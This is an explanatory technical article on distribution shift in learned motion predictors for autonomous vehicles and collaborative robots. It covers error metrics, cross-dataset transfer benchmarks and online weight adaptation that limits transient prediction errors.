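# Distribution shift in learned motion predictors, and online adaptation that limits transient errors

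## What motion predictors do and what happens when their data change

Motion prediction is forecasting where people, vehicles and other moving agents will go next, based on their recent motion and surroundings. Self-driving vehicles and collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, rely on it because their planners must choose the machine's own motion before the other agents' next movements can be observed. Early predictors extrapolated with hand-written physical rules such as constant velocity. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), reports that neural networks trained on recorded motion now dominate the benchmarks.

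A learned motion predictor is trained on recordings of particular roads and people, and its errors usually grow in a different city or beside a different worker. They can also grow in a familiar place if the people there change how they move. Any such difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called a distribution shift. One response is online adaptation, which updates the model's weights during use based on the errors of its recent predictions. These updates can shorten a period of bad predictions after a shift, but they can also cause one.

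### Inputs and outputs

A self-driving vehicle near a junction tracks an approaching car's position several times a second and holds a map of the lanes. Its motion predictor takes the last few seconds of that track, the tracks of other road users and the map, and outputs the car's future positions. The prediction horizon is how far ahead it predicts, in seconds or time steps. Public driving datasets fix the lengths of the history and the horizon so that results can be compared. Waymo's dataset uses one second of history and an eight-second horizon, while Argoverse 2 uses five seconds of history and a six-second horizon. The car's past motion may not show whether it will turn or go straight, so road predictors usually output several candidate paths (six is common), often with a probability for each.

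*Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) presents a model that predicts how each of a person's joints will move over the next second, based on past frames of the person and a robot arm. The study uses the CHICO dataset, which contains recordings of 20 operators working beside robot arms on assembly lines. Each frame holds the three-dimensional positions of 15 body joints, or 45 numbers.

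Both tasks have the same form, which Abuduweili and Liu (2019), in *Robust Online Model Adaptation by Extended Kalman Filter with Exponential Moving Average*, write as

Yₜ = f(θ, Xₜ).

Here Xₜ stacks the latest n observations, from xₜ back to xₜ₋ₙ₊₁, and Yₜ stacks the next m positions, yₜ₊₁ to yₜ₊ₘ. The function f is the network, and θ is its weights, the numbers learned in training. A hat marks an estimate, so Ŷₜ is the predicted path and Yₜ the actual one. In the experiments, the networks used 20 past steps to predict 50 future ones for cars on a US highway, and 20 to predict 10 for human wrists. These networks predict one step, then feed the result back in to predict the next, so a mistake in the first step affects all the later ones. A model whose weights stay fixed after training is called a frozen predictor.

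### Measuring the error

Suppose a predictor outputs three candidate paths for the car at the junction, each four steps long, and the car drives straight on. The table gives invented distances, in metres, between each predicted position and the true one.

| Candidate path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | MSE (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on, too fast | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.125 |
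| B: straight on, wrong speed midway | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| C: left turn | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 62.5 |

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of the distances along the path. Final displacement error (FDE) is the last distance alone. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each distance before averaging, which gives large misses more weight: the last step supplies half of path A's ADE but 72% of its MSE. MSE also comes in squared units, and a square root turns it back into something one can picture. Abuduweili and Liu give their frozen highway model an MSE of 2.559 m², or roughly 1.6 m. (Their printed formula omits the square, though their units include it.)

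For a predictor with several outputs, the usual scores count only the best one. The minimum FDE (minFDE) is 1.0 m here, from path B. The minimum ADE (minADE) depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues pick the path with the best endpoint and average the error along it, which gives path B's 2.0 m. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) takes the smallest average error of any path, which gives path A's 1.5 m. Two papers can therefore report different minADE values for identical predictions. Neither definition penalizes the left turn, however wrong it was, but its error still affects a planner that has to act on all three paths.

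Workbench studies use the mean per-joint position error, the average distance between predicted and true joint positions. On CHICO, Liu and colleagues report an error of about 13 mm at 80 milliseconds ahead and 79 mm at one second. This average can hide a large error at one joint. If 14 joints are off by 10 mm and one wrist by 150 mm, the mean is only 19 mm, and the wrist may be the part nearest the robot.

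Prediction error grows with the horizon, but the rate varies. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (2022) describes the growth as usually exponential. On CHICO, the growth slows as the horizon lengthens. On another dataset that Liu and colleagues tested, which records people interacting with a four-legged robot, error rises twentyfold between 100 milliseconds and one second. Plotting error against horizon for each case is safer than assuming a curve.

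### Why the task labels itself

Most supervised learning needs someone to supply the right answers, but a motion predictor in use can get them by tracking where the car goes. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) call this the "auto-labeling nature" of the task in *T4P*, a method for adapting road predictors during use. The label is the motion that followed the prediction, and the wait for it is the label delay.

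How long the system waits before updating is partly a choice. After one time step, it can check only the first predicted position. Abuduweili and Liu update the predictor using that single step. Park and colleagues wait for the whole horizon, three or six seconds in their tests, and update using the complete path. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* explains that a short wait may give too little information about the rest of the horizon, while after a long wait the driver's behavior may already have changed.

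The free labels contain tracking errors and cover only motion. For training sets, annotators mark the objects, link them across frames and often smooth the resulting paths, as Wang and colleagues describe. A vehicle on the road has only its own tracker's output. Whether a driver intended to change lanes is not directly observable, so the free labels cannot be used to correct an intention forecast.

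### Three kinds of distribution shift

The simplest kind of shift is a change in the inputs. The predictor meets situations that its training data covered thinly or missed, although people in those situations may behave by the same rules as everyone else. The network has fitted the relation between X and Y only where it had examples, and elsewhere it extrapolates. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses a driving dataset whose test portion includes two cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, that are absent from the training portion. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) creates such gaps deliberately. In one test, a model trains on varied street layouts and then faces a structurally different group, such as a fast, straight corridor with few crossings. In another, which held out the scenes with the most background traffic, minADE rose by an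 average of 24% across five models.

The relation between input and future can also shift, so that the same X leads to a different Y. For example, two drivers may approach the same junction at the same speed, but one brakes earlier than the other. Park and colleagues list driver demographics and driving habits among the causes of shift, and Abuduweili and Liu (2021), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptation Algorithms for Multitask Prediction Networks*, note more generally that a model that works for one person may fail for another. Ordinary test scores may already include some of this shift. Liu and colleagues trained on 14 CHICO operators and tested on four others, so their 79 mm error includes the effect of whatever those four did differently.

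Time variance means that the relation between input and output changes during use. The late-braking driver differs from the training data but behaves consistently, while a worker who tires over a shift, or learns to trust the robot and reaches closer to it, changes over time. In *Online Model Adaptation with Feedforward Compensation*, a 2023 conference paper, Abuduweili and Liu write the true relation as Y = f(t, X) and bound how fast it can change. For the same input, the outputs at times t and s may differ by at most ε|t − s|. Their toy case is y = sin x + εt, with x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the drift adds 1.0 to the output after 100 steps, which is more than the whole range of the sine term. A frozen model that had fitted the sine perfectly would then have an error of 1.0.

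Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and futures concept shift. Wang and colleagues also list label shift, a change in the mix of futures, such as more left turns. That mix depends only on which inputs occur and which futures follow them, so label shift must come from covariate shift, concept shift, or both.

A real case can fit more than one category. Rain slows traffic, which changes the inputs, and it also lengthens braking, which changes the motion that follows from a given speed. The classification also depends on what the engineer chose to measure. If X included a reading of the road surface, the braking example would become a change in inputs. Similarly, a tiring worker's motion would appear less time-variant if the model took hours on shift as an input.

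### The adaptation loop

At every time step t, an online adaptation method does the following, in the form that Abuduweili and Liu give it:

1. Observe the true position yₜ.
2. Compare it with ŷₜ, the prediction made one step earlier.
3. Update the weights from θ̂ₜ₋₁ to θ̂ₜ so as to reduce that error.
4. Predict the next m steps with the new weights, Ŷₜ = f(θ̂ₜ, Xₜ).

Update rules range from plain gradient descent to Kalman filters. As a simple example, a predictor with a single weight, θ, forecasts that a worker's wrist will move θ times as far in the next step as it did in the last. Training has set θ to 1, so after a 10 mm movement the predictor forecasts another 10 mm. The wrist moves only 8 mm, a ratio of 0.8, and the update rule moves θ halfway towards that ratio, to 0.9. The next forecast is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 mm. If the worker keeps slowing at the same rate, the wrist moves 6.4 mm, so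 the adapted predictor is off by 0.8 mm. A frozen predictor would still forecast 8 mm and be off by 1.6 mm.

The loop fits the predictor's weights to recent motion and uses them to predict the next few steps. Abuduweili and Liu state that this assumes the true weights change slowly. They describe the aim as "local overfitting", in which the predictor gives up some generality to be more accurate for the current person and moment. The assumption fails when behaviour changes faster than the updates can follow.

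### Transient error and robustness

A transient error is a short-lived rise in prediction error, described by its height and duration. The recovery time is the time from the change in the data until the error is back near its earlier level. Averaging over many forecasts hides a transient error. If a predictor is off by 1 m on 95 forecasts and by 6 m on five in a row, its average error over the hundred is 1.25 m, which looks like a slightly worse model, even though a planner would have had five consecutive forecasts that were badly wrong.

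Abuduweili and Liu call an algorithm robust when it efficiently fits a trained model to data unlike the training set "without generating big transient errors". They do not specify how big is too big or how quick is efficient, so anyone who applies the definition has to set both limits. Their experiments score the methods mainly by accuracy and squared error over the whole test. These measures test whether a method adapts efficiently more than whether it avoids big transient errors.

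Transient errors have two sources. One is a change in the data, after which the weights stay wrong until the adaptation loop has gathered enough evidence to correct them. The other is ordinary variation in speed. In *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2018) forecast the motion of a single wrist joint and adapted the network's last layer during prediction. They still saw occasional peaks in the error, which they attributed to changes of velocity. People change speed constantly, so a peak alone is weak evidence of a distribution shift.

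The update is the other source of error. Suppose the toy wrist now moves at a steady 10 mm per step, which the frozen weight of 1 forecasts exactly, and the tracker misreads one movement as 16 mm. The same halfway rule moves θ to 1.3, so the next forecast is 1.3 × 16 = 20.8 mm. Because the predictor feeds each forecast back in, the error compounds, and the forecast places the wrist 886 mm away after ten steps instead of 100 mm. The frozen predictor uses the bad reading too, but it forecasts 16 mm per step, or 160 mm in all, so it misses by 60 mm while the adapted one misses by 786 mm. When the tracker correctly reads the next movement as 10 mm, the frozen predictor is exact again. For the adapted predictor, the new ratio of 10/16 pulls θ down to about 0.96, and its ten-step forecast is now 18 mm short.

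Real networks have more weights and gentler update rules, but they face the same kind of hazard. Abuduweili and Liu warn that samples with very large errors are probably anomalies and may destabilise the adaptation. Park and colleagues describe slower damage, in which updates from a few delayed samples erode what the network learned in training. In one of their tests, a predictor trained on one driving dataset and run on another had a minADE of 0.431 m when frozen and 0.516 m when adapted with an existing method called DUA. Running a frozen copy alongside the adapted predictor helps show whether a rise in error comes from the data or the update. If both errors rise by about as much, the data have probably changed. If the adapted predictor's error rises much further, the update is the likely cause.

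## Measuring how much a frozen predictor loses on new data

Before deciding whether a predictor needs online adaptation, an engineer has to know how much accuracy it loses on new data when frozen. The test needs data that differ from the training set in a known way. Engineers commonly get such data by training the model on one dataset and testing it on another, or by re-splitting a single dataset so that unusual scenes appear only in the test portion.

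Switching datasets tests a real move to new cities and roads, but the sensors, labels and file formats change at the same time. Re-splitting one dataset keeps those fixed, but can only test differences that it already contains. The CHICO test similarly held out operators from training.

### Re-splitting one dataset

ControlledShifts, which Navarro and colleagues published in August 2026, re-splits about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset. Each re-split ranks or groups the scenes by one property and holds out an extreme 15% for testing. The models train on 70% of the scenes, and the remaining 15%, which resemble the training scenes, serve for validation. The loss is the rise in error from the validation scenes to the held-out ones. There are three re-splits:

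- **Background agents.** Human annotators had already marked which road users affect how the self-driving car drives. All the others count as background. The held-out scenes are the ones with the most background agents, and the test deletes, or masks, those agents. Ideally, this would leave the predictions unchanged.
- **Safety relevance.** The held-out scenes score highest on a measure of how much the car must anticipate to avoid an accident, for example because several vehicles will cross its path.
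- **Road layout.** An algorithm turns each map into a graph of connected lanes and groups similar graphs. The held-out scenes come from the most distinct groups, which are mostly long, straight corridors.

Navarro and colleagues tested four predictors built on transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input are relevant to each other. The smallest, AutoBot, has 1.5 million weights and the largest, MTR, has 27 million. They also trained a naive baseline, a small network that receives only the past track of the vehicle it predicts, without the map or other road users. The table gives the average change in error across all five models.

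| Held-out scenes | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 15% (control) | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Most background agents, masked | +23.8% | +21.1% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +13.6% | +10.9% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layout | +12.7% | +13.0% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

Miss rate is the share of scenes in which no candidate path comes within a set distance of the true path. Collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another agent's true path.

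In the background test, the collision rate fell because masking removes the background agents from the collision count, and the predicted paths rarely came close to the agents that remained. The naive baseline confirms that better forecasts did not cause the fall. It never receives other agents as input, so masking them cannot change its predictions, but its collision rate still fell by 12% while its minADE rose by 6%.

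The baseline also helps to explain the 24% rise in minADE. Its own minADE rose by 6%, which must be because the crowded scenes are harder to predict, regardless of the masking. The four transformers' minADE rose by 23% to 35%, and much of the difference probably comes from their reliance on other road users. *CausalAgents* (2022), which introduced the masking test, reports that the effect of masking varies widely between scenes. In most scenes, minADE changed by 0.1 m or less, but in some it changed by more than 1 m and occasionally by 8 m. It improved in a significant fraction of scenes.

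Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per re-split, so small differences between models may be noise. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros et al., 2025) trained four predictors nine times each on different splits of Argoverse 2. Among the ControlledShifts models, AutoBot's scores varied widely from run to run, while Wayformer's varied little.

### Why the percentage loss can mislead

On the road-layout test, the naive baseline's minADE rose 0.4%, from 2.699 m to 2.709 m, while Wayformer's rose 10.2%, from 1.040 m to 1.145 m. The baseline's error on the held-out scenes is still more than twice Wayformer's. Its error rose less because it does not use the map, so an unusual map cannot affect its predictions, and because a long, straight corridor suits a model that extrapolates from past motion. Its minFDE even fell by 4.6%.

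Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. For each error measure, they divide a reference model's error by the tested model's error, once on the validation scenes and once on the held-out scenes:

score = √(ρ_validation × ρ_held-out), where ρ = reference error / model error.

They then average the result over the four measures in the table and brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability that the model gave its best path. The reference is the naive baseline on the same scenes for the quality score, and the same model trained and tested on the random split for the stability score. For both, a score above 1 means a lower error than the reference.

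Wayformer's minADE on the road-layout test gives a quality of √(2.699/1.040 × 2.709/1.145) ≈ 2.48. Its errors on the random split were 0.880 m and 0.887 m, so its stability is √(0.880/1.040 × 0.887/1.145) ≈ 0.81. Averaging each model's published scores over the three re-splits gives almost opposite rankings:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.80 | 0.95 |
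| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 27.2 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive baseline | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The stability score can hide a loss of accuracy because it includes the collision rate. MTR scores 0.991 on the background test, which suggests almost no loss, although its minADE rose by 24%. The four accuracy measures alone average about 0.93, but the collision rate contributes 1.23, mostly because the masked scenes contain fewer agents to hit. Engineers who use the score should check each measure separately.

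### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted three driving datasets to one format and trained three predictors on each. These are the brier-minFDE results for MTR, with lower values better:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
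| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

The measured loss depends on the baseline. The Waymo-trained model's error rises 46%, from 2.13 on Waymo to 3.10 on nuScenes. However, a model trained on nuScenes has an error of 2.86 there, and the Waymo-trained model's error is only 8% higher. Most of the 46% increase therefore reflects how hard nuScenes is to predict, which no transfer method can change. Comparing with a model trained on the target data removes the effect of difficulty and gives a closer estimate of how much adaptation might recover.

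The target-trained model has to be good, though. nuScenes supplied only 32,000 training trajectories, and an MTR trained on all three datasets together reached 2.27 on nuScenes. The Waymo model is 37% worse than that.

The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo, then trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. One predictor was their own small model, which represents paths as polynomials. The table gives the average error, in metres, of this model's most likely path.

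| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.139 |
| Waymo | 1.464 | 0.821 |

Yao and colleagues compared each model's error on the new dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on. The Argoverse 2 model's error did not rise on Waymo, while the Waymo model's error rose by 78% on Argoverse 2. They concluded that training on the larger Waymo dataset had made the model generalize worse. However, the Waymo model transfers better when each model is compared with the one trained on the target dataset. The Argoverse 2 model is 39% worse than the Waymo model on Waymo, while the Waymo model is only 26% worse than the Argoverse 2 model on Argoverse 2. This agrees with Feng and colleagues, whose Waymo-trained models transferred best.

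A model's rank on the dataset it was trained on is also a poor guide to its rank on other datasets. Schumann and colleagues took predictors trained on Argoverse 2, which contains mostly US roads, and tested them on German roundabouts. Their minADE was 3.1 to 5.8 m, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 m for the same designs trained on the roundabouts. FJMP had done about as well as Wayformer on Argoverse 2, but its minADE on the roundabouts was 5.8 m, compared with 3.2 m for Wayformer.

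### Transfer that works better in one direction

A predictor often transfers well from dataset A to dataset B but poorly from B to A. The ETH/UCY recordings of pedestrians in Zurich and Cyprus are a standard test of this. In *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022) trained models on one of the five scenes at a time and tested them on the other four, which gives 20 train-test pairs. The models received 3.2 seconds of motion and predicted the next 4.8 seconds.

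With adaptation turned off, Ivanovic and colleagues' predictor had an average ADE of 0.63 m across the 20 pairs of scenes. Its ADE was 0.59 m when trained on the ETH university scene and tested on Zara2, a pavement in Cyprus, and 1.13 m in the other direction. They link such asymmetries to differences in region and layout.

The difficulty of each scene probably explains much of the gap. Whichever scene the predictor trained on, its error was 0.87 to 1.13 m on the ETH scene and 0.39 to 0.56 m on the Hotel scene. The direction of the gap also depends on the model. An older predictor, S-STGCNN, did worse from ETH to Zara2 (1.31 m) than from Zara2 to ETH (0.98 m). The comparison leaves out the error of a model trained on each target scene, which is needed to separate transfer loss from scene difficulty.

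Differences in variety between datasets are another cause of the loss. Feng and colleagues found that Waymo contains about twice as many turns as nuScenes or Argoverse 2. To rule out dataset size, they trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset. On Waymo, the nuScenes model still scored 6.88, compared with 3.22 for the Waymo model (lower is better). On nuScenes, the Waymo model scored 4.42, compared with 3.38 for the nuScenes model.

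Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict such results before running any transfer test. They trained one network on 24 datasets to summarize each agent's motion as 32 numbers, then described each dataset by the mean and spread of those numbers. To compare datasets, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. For two bell curves with the same mean and spreads σ_P and σ_Q, it is

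D(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + σ_P²/(2σ_Q²) − ½.

Here P stands for the new data and Q for the training data. If the new data are narrow (σ_P = 1) and the training data wide (σ_Q = 10), the divergence is about 1.8. If the training data are narrow and the new data wide, it is about 47, because the training data leave most of the new data uncovered. For the real datasets, the divergence is 358 with Waymo as the training data and nuScenes as the new data, and 36,602 the other way round.

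Westny and colleagues then trained a predictor on each dataset and tested it, frozen, on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. Across these pairs, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with minADE. Measures that ignore direction stayed below 0.5, and the ratio of average speeds alone reached 0.62. An engineer could use the divergence to choose which existing dataset to train on for a new site. However, minADE on the target depends on both transfer loss and how hard the target is to predict, so part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between datasets.

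### What a cross-dataset gap mixes together

A gap between two datasets reflects both real differences in roads and behavior and differences in how the two teams recorded and labelled their data. Sampling rate is the most damaging of the latter. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 1 m between readings at 10 Hz and 5 m between readings at 2 Hz. A network trained at 10 Hz has no input for the time between readings, so it processes 5 m steps as if the car were travelling at 50 m/s.

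Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, measured the effect on Argoverse 2. They trained a small network at 10 Hz, then thinned the histories in the test data to 5, 2 and 1 Hz. When they fed in the sparse points unchanged, the ADE was between 17 and 38 m, while simply assuming constant velocity gave 4.4 to 5.1 m. Filling the gaps by drawing straight lines between the sparse points removed most of the damage:

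| ADE (m) | 10 Hz | 5 Hz | 2 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz network, gaps filled | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.18 |
| Network trained at that rate | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.75 |

At 2 Hz, the network trained at that rate is barely better than the one trained at 10 Hz, so almost all the remaining loss comes from the missing readings. At 1 Hz, about 0.4 m of the 1.1 m loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test rates, which filling the gaps with straight lines does not fully correct.

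Ivanovic and colleagues encountered the reverse case when they moved a model from nuScenes, annotated at 2 Hz, to Lyft's dataset, annotated at 10 Hz. Before adaptation, the model's predictions overshot the true paths, and they attribute the overshoot to the change in rate. Giving the model every fifth Lyft position would have restored the 2 Hz spacing, so part of the gain from adaptation on this pair came from correcting a difference in data format.

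Differences in coordinate conventions can cause similar errors. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a driving planner trained on nuScenes, where forward is the y axis, and run on Argoverse 2, where forward is the x axis. In one scene, chosen because the error was large, the planned path went 15 m sideways instead of 27 m forward, and the final error was 31.1 m. Rotating the coordinates by 90 degrees would remove that mismatch.

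Map labels also differ. Lyft and Argoverse 2 label the lanes that run through junctions, while nuScenes and Waymo do not. An engineer can delete a label that only the new map has, but a model trained with a label that the new map lacks needs to be retrained without it. Yao and colleagues removed junction labels from their training data for this reason.

Matching the formats of two datasets can change the prediction task. Yao and colleagues lengthened the history in Waymo's scenes from 1.1 to 5 seconds to match Argoverse 2. Waymo had selected vehicles that were about to do something hard to predict, and the longer history may already include the maneuver. After the change, the vehicles' real movements deviated less from constant-velocity forecasts, so the Waymo task had become easier. Yao and colleagues also suspect that Argoverse 2's noisier tracks hurt models trained on Waymo's cleaner ones,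 but did not test this.

| Difference | Remedy without learning | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | Resample to the training rate | Motion between sparse readings |
| Coordinate axes | Rotate | Nothing |
| Spacing of map points | Interpolate | Detail missing from the coarser map |
| Extra labels on the new map | Delete them | Nothing |
| Labels missing from the new map | None; retrain without them | Information lost |
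| History length | Shorten the longer history | A possible change in difficulty |
| Tracking noise | Smooth past positions | Noise that only later readings could remove |
| Road layout and behavior | None | The whole difference |

Testing across cities within one dataset removes most of the format differences at once. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, another driving dataset, and measured brier-minFDE:

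| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The loss relative to a model trained in the target city ranges from 23% for the Pittsburgh model in Boston to 104% for the Singapore model in Pittsburgh. These results come from a small model trained on little data, and larger models may lose less. Feng and colleagues suggest that the Singapore model transfers worst because Singapore drives on the left. Mirroring the coordinates might remove some of that loss without any learning.

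## Separating a fixed difference from a change over time

An error averaged over a whole dataset does not show whether a frozen predictor misses by a constant amount or by a growing one. Suppose two workers each repeat a task 80 times beside a robot. Worker A always reaches 40 mm further left than the people in the training data. Worker B starts out reaching like the people in the training data, but drifts 1 mm further left with each repetition. A frozen predictor would miss by about 40 mm on average for both. A single correction learned in the first few repetitions would remove A's error for the rest of the task. For B, a single correction learned at repetition 20 would leave the predictor 60 mm off by repetition 80.

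The predictor therefore needs to adapt only briefly to worker A, but it must keep updating for worker B as long as the drift lasts. *Adaptive prediction theory combining offline and online learning* (2025) applies this distinction to the model's parameters, keeping some at the values learned offline and adapting only the time-varying ones during use.

### An upper bound on the error

In their 2023 paper, Abuduweili and Liu derive a limit on the error of a predictor that has just learned from one past sample. Let Yₜ = f(t, Xₜ) be the path that a person actually takes after time t, and let f̂ be the network with weights θₜ. The derivation needs three constants:

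- **K** limits how much the person's future can differ between two inputs at the same moment: ‖f(t, Xₜ) − f(t, Xₛ)‖ ≤ K‖Xₜ − Xₛ‖.
- **K̂** sets the same kind of limit on the network's predictions.
- **δ** (the ε of the earlier drift example) limits how much the response to one fixed input can change per time step: ‖f(t, Xₛ) − f(s, Xₛ)‖ ≤ δ|t − s|.

These limits need to hold only over the last L steps, which the system stores in a memory buffer. At time t, the system updates its weights on a stored sample (Xₛ, Yₛ) and then predicts from the current input Xₜ. Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the error into three parts:

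Yₜ − f̂(θₜ, Xₜ) = [Yₜ − Yₛ] + [Yₛ − f̂(θₜ, Xₛ)] + [f̂(θₜ, Xₛ) − f̂(θₜ, Xₜ)].

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so each part can have its own limit:

1. Yₜ − Yₛ is the difference between the person's path now and the path in the stored sample. Both the input and the time have changed. Adding and subtracting f(t, Xₛ), the path that the person would take now from the old input, separates the two changes and gives at most K‖Xₜ − Xₛ‖ + δ(t − s).
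2. Yₛ − f̂(θₜ, Xₛ) is the fitting error, the amount by which the updated network still misses the sample it has just learned from.
3. f̂(θₜ, Xₛ) − f̂(θₜ, Xₜ) is the difference between the network's own predictions for the two inputs, at most K̂‖Xₜ − Xₛ‖.

Together they give

error ≤ (K + K̂)‖Xₜ − Xₛ‖ + δ(t − s) + ‖Yₛ − f̂(θₜ, Xₛ)‖.

For example, let K = K̂ = 1 and δ = 0.2 mm per step. Suppose the stored input differs from the current one by 10 mm, is 50 steps old, and has a fitting error of 3 mm. The error is then at most 20 + 10 + 3 = 33 mm. If the worker returns to exactly the stored input and the network fits it perfectly, the error can still reach 10 mm because of time variance alone.

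### The latest sample or the most similar one

The system can choose which stored sample to learn from. Most online adaptation uses the latest one, an approach Abuduweili and Liu call feedback adaptation. That sample is only one step old, so drift adds at most δ, but its input may be unlike the current one. Their alternative, feedforward adaptation, uses the stored sample whose input is most similar to the current one. This shrinks the distance term, but the sample may be up to L steps old. The latest sample is therefore better when behaviour changes quickly, and the most similar one is better when it changes slowly.

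They work through the drifting sine example from earlier, y = sin x + δt, with each x drawn at random. The slope of sin x never exceeds 1, so K = 1. They limit the slope of their small network to 0.25, which makes K + K̂ = 1.25. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average ⅓ apart, so the expected bound for the latest sample is 1.25/3 + δ. For the most similar of L samples, they take the average distance as 1/(L + 2) and the age as L, which gives 1.25/(L + 2) + δL. This bound is smallest when the buffer size is L = √(1.25/δ) − 2.

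| Drift per step, δ | Best buffer size | Bound, most similar sample | Bound, latest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 1 (the latest only) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At δ = 0.2, a buffer of two samples would raise the bound to 0.71. An oversized buffer also raises the bound. With 100 samples, it is 0.11 at δ = 0.001 but 1.01 at δ = 0.01. In Abuduweili and Liu's simulation, a buffer of 100 likewise worked well at the slower drift and poorly at the faster one. The latest sample became the better choice above δ ≈ 0.1.

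The formula is loose, however. Any of the L samples is equally likely to be the most similar, so its average age is about half of L. The distance 1/(L + 2) is exact only for L = 1 and is nearly twice the true value for large buffers. Correcting the age and the distance roughly halves the 0.07 and barely changes the best buffer size, but it moves the crossover for a two-sample buffer from 0.10 to 0.31. The simulation's crossover was still near 0.1, probably because the bound adds K and K̂ as if the network's curve always sloped the opposite way to the true one. The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to calculate a threshold from.

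Random inputs also exaggerate the benefit of searching. In real motion data, consecutive inputs share all but one of their positions, so the latest sample is already similar to the current input. Searching helps most when movements repeat. Abuduweili and Liu recorded a robot arm whose motion repeated about every 420 steps, and their method often selected samples about 420 steps old.

A system can choose past samples by both time and similarity. Statisticians have studied the same problem as estimating a regression function that changes smoothly over time. *Nonparametric regression for locally stationary time series* (2013) estimates such a function with kernels that give a past sample less weight the older it is or the more its input differs from the current one.

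### A stationarity test for choosing the sample

Using the bound directly would require K, K̂ and δ, which are unknown in practice. Abuduweili and Liu instead test whether the recorded series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties, such as its mean and spread, stay the same over time. They use the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which looks for a unit root. A series with a unit root carries every random shock forward for good, so it wanders without returning to a stable level. A low p-value is evidence against a unit root. The procedure is:

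1. Test the series, for example the training data. If p is below 0.1, learn from the most similar sample.
2. Otherwise, take the difference between each value and the one before it, and test again. For positions, this means predicting velocity. If p is now below 0.1, learn from the most similar sample in the differenced data.
3. If the differenced series also fails, learn from the latest sample.

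Differencing turns a steady drift into a constant offset. In the sine example, yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = sin xₜ₊₁ − sin xₜ + δ, so the term δt becomes the constant δ.

Abuduweili and Liu ran the test on four robotics datasets: THÖR (people walking indoors), Assembly (a person's arm as they build LEGO objects), NGSIM (cars on a US highway), and their own robot-arm recordings. The positions passed in THÖR (p = 0.005), Assembly (p = 0.004) and, narrowly, the robot-arm data (p = 0.09). The NGSIM positions failed (p = 0.34), but the NGSIM velocities passed.

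This check can mislead because it examines the series, while δ describes the relation between input and future. The position of a car moving at constant speed keeps growing, so the series is not stationary, but the rule "next position = last position + last movement" never changes. The relation can also change while the series still looks stationary. Suppose that in the morning, whenever a worker's hand strays 10 mm to the right of its usual path, it is 5 mm to the right at the next reading. By the afternoon the worker overcorrects, and the hand is 5 mm to the left at the next reading. The positions still fluctuate around the same path, so the series would probably pass, although the same input now leads to a deviation in the opposite direction. A test on the training data also cannot detect a drift that begins once the predictor is in use.

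Another of the paper's experiments casts further doubt on the rule. Abuduweili and Liu left a series of daily exchange rates undifferenced to match earlier studies, although it had failed the test (p = 0.53). Using the most similar sample still gave a lower error than using the latest one, 0.589 against 0.619.

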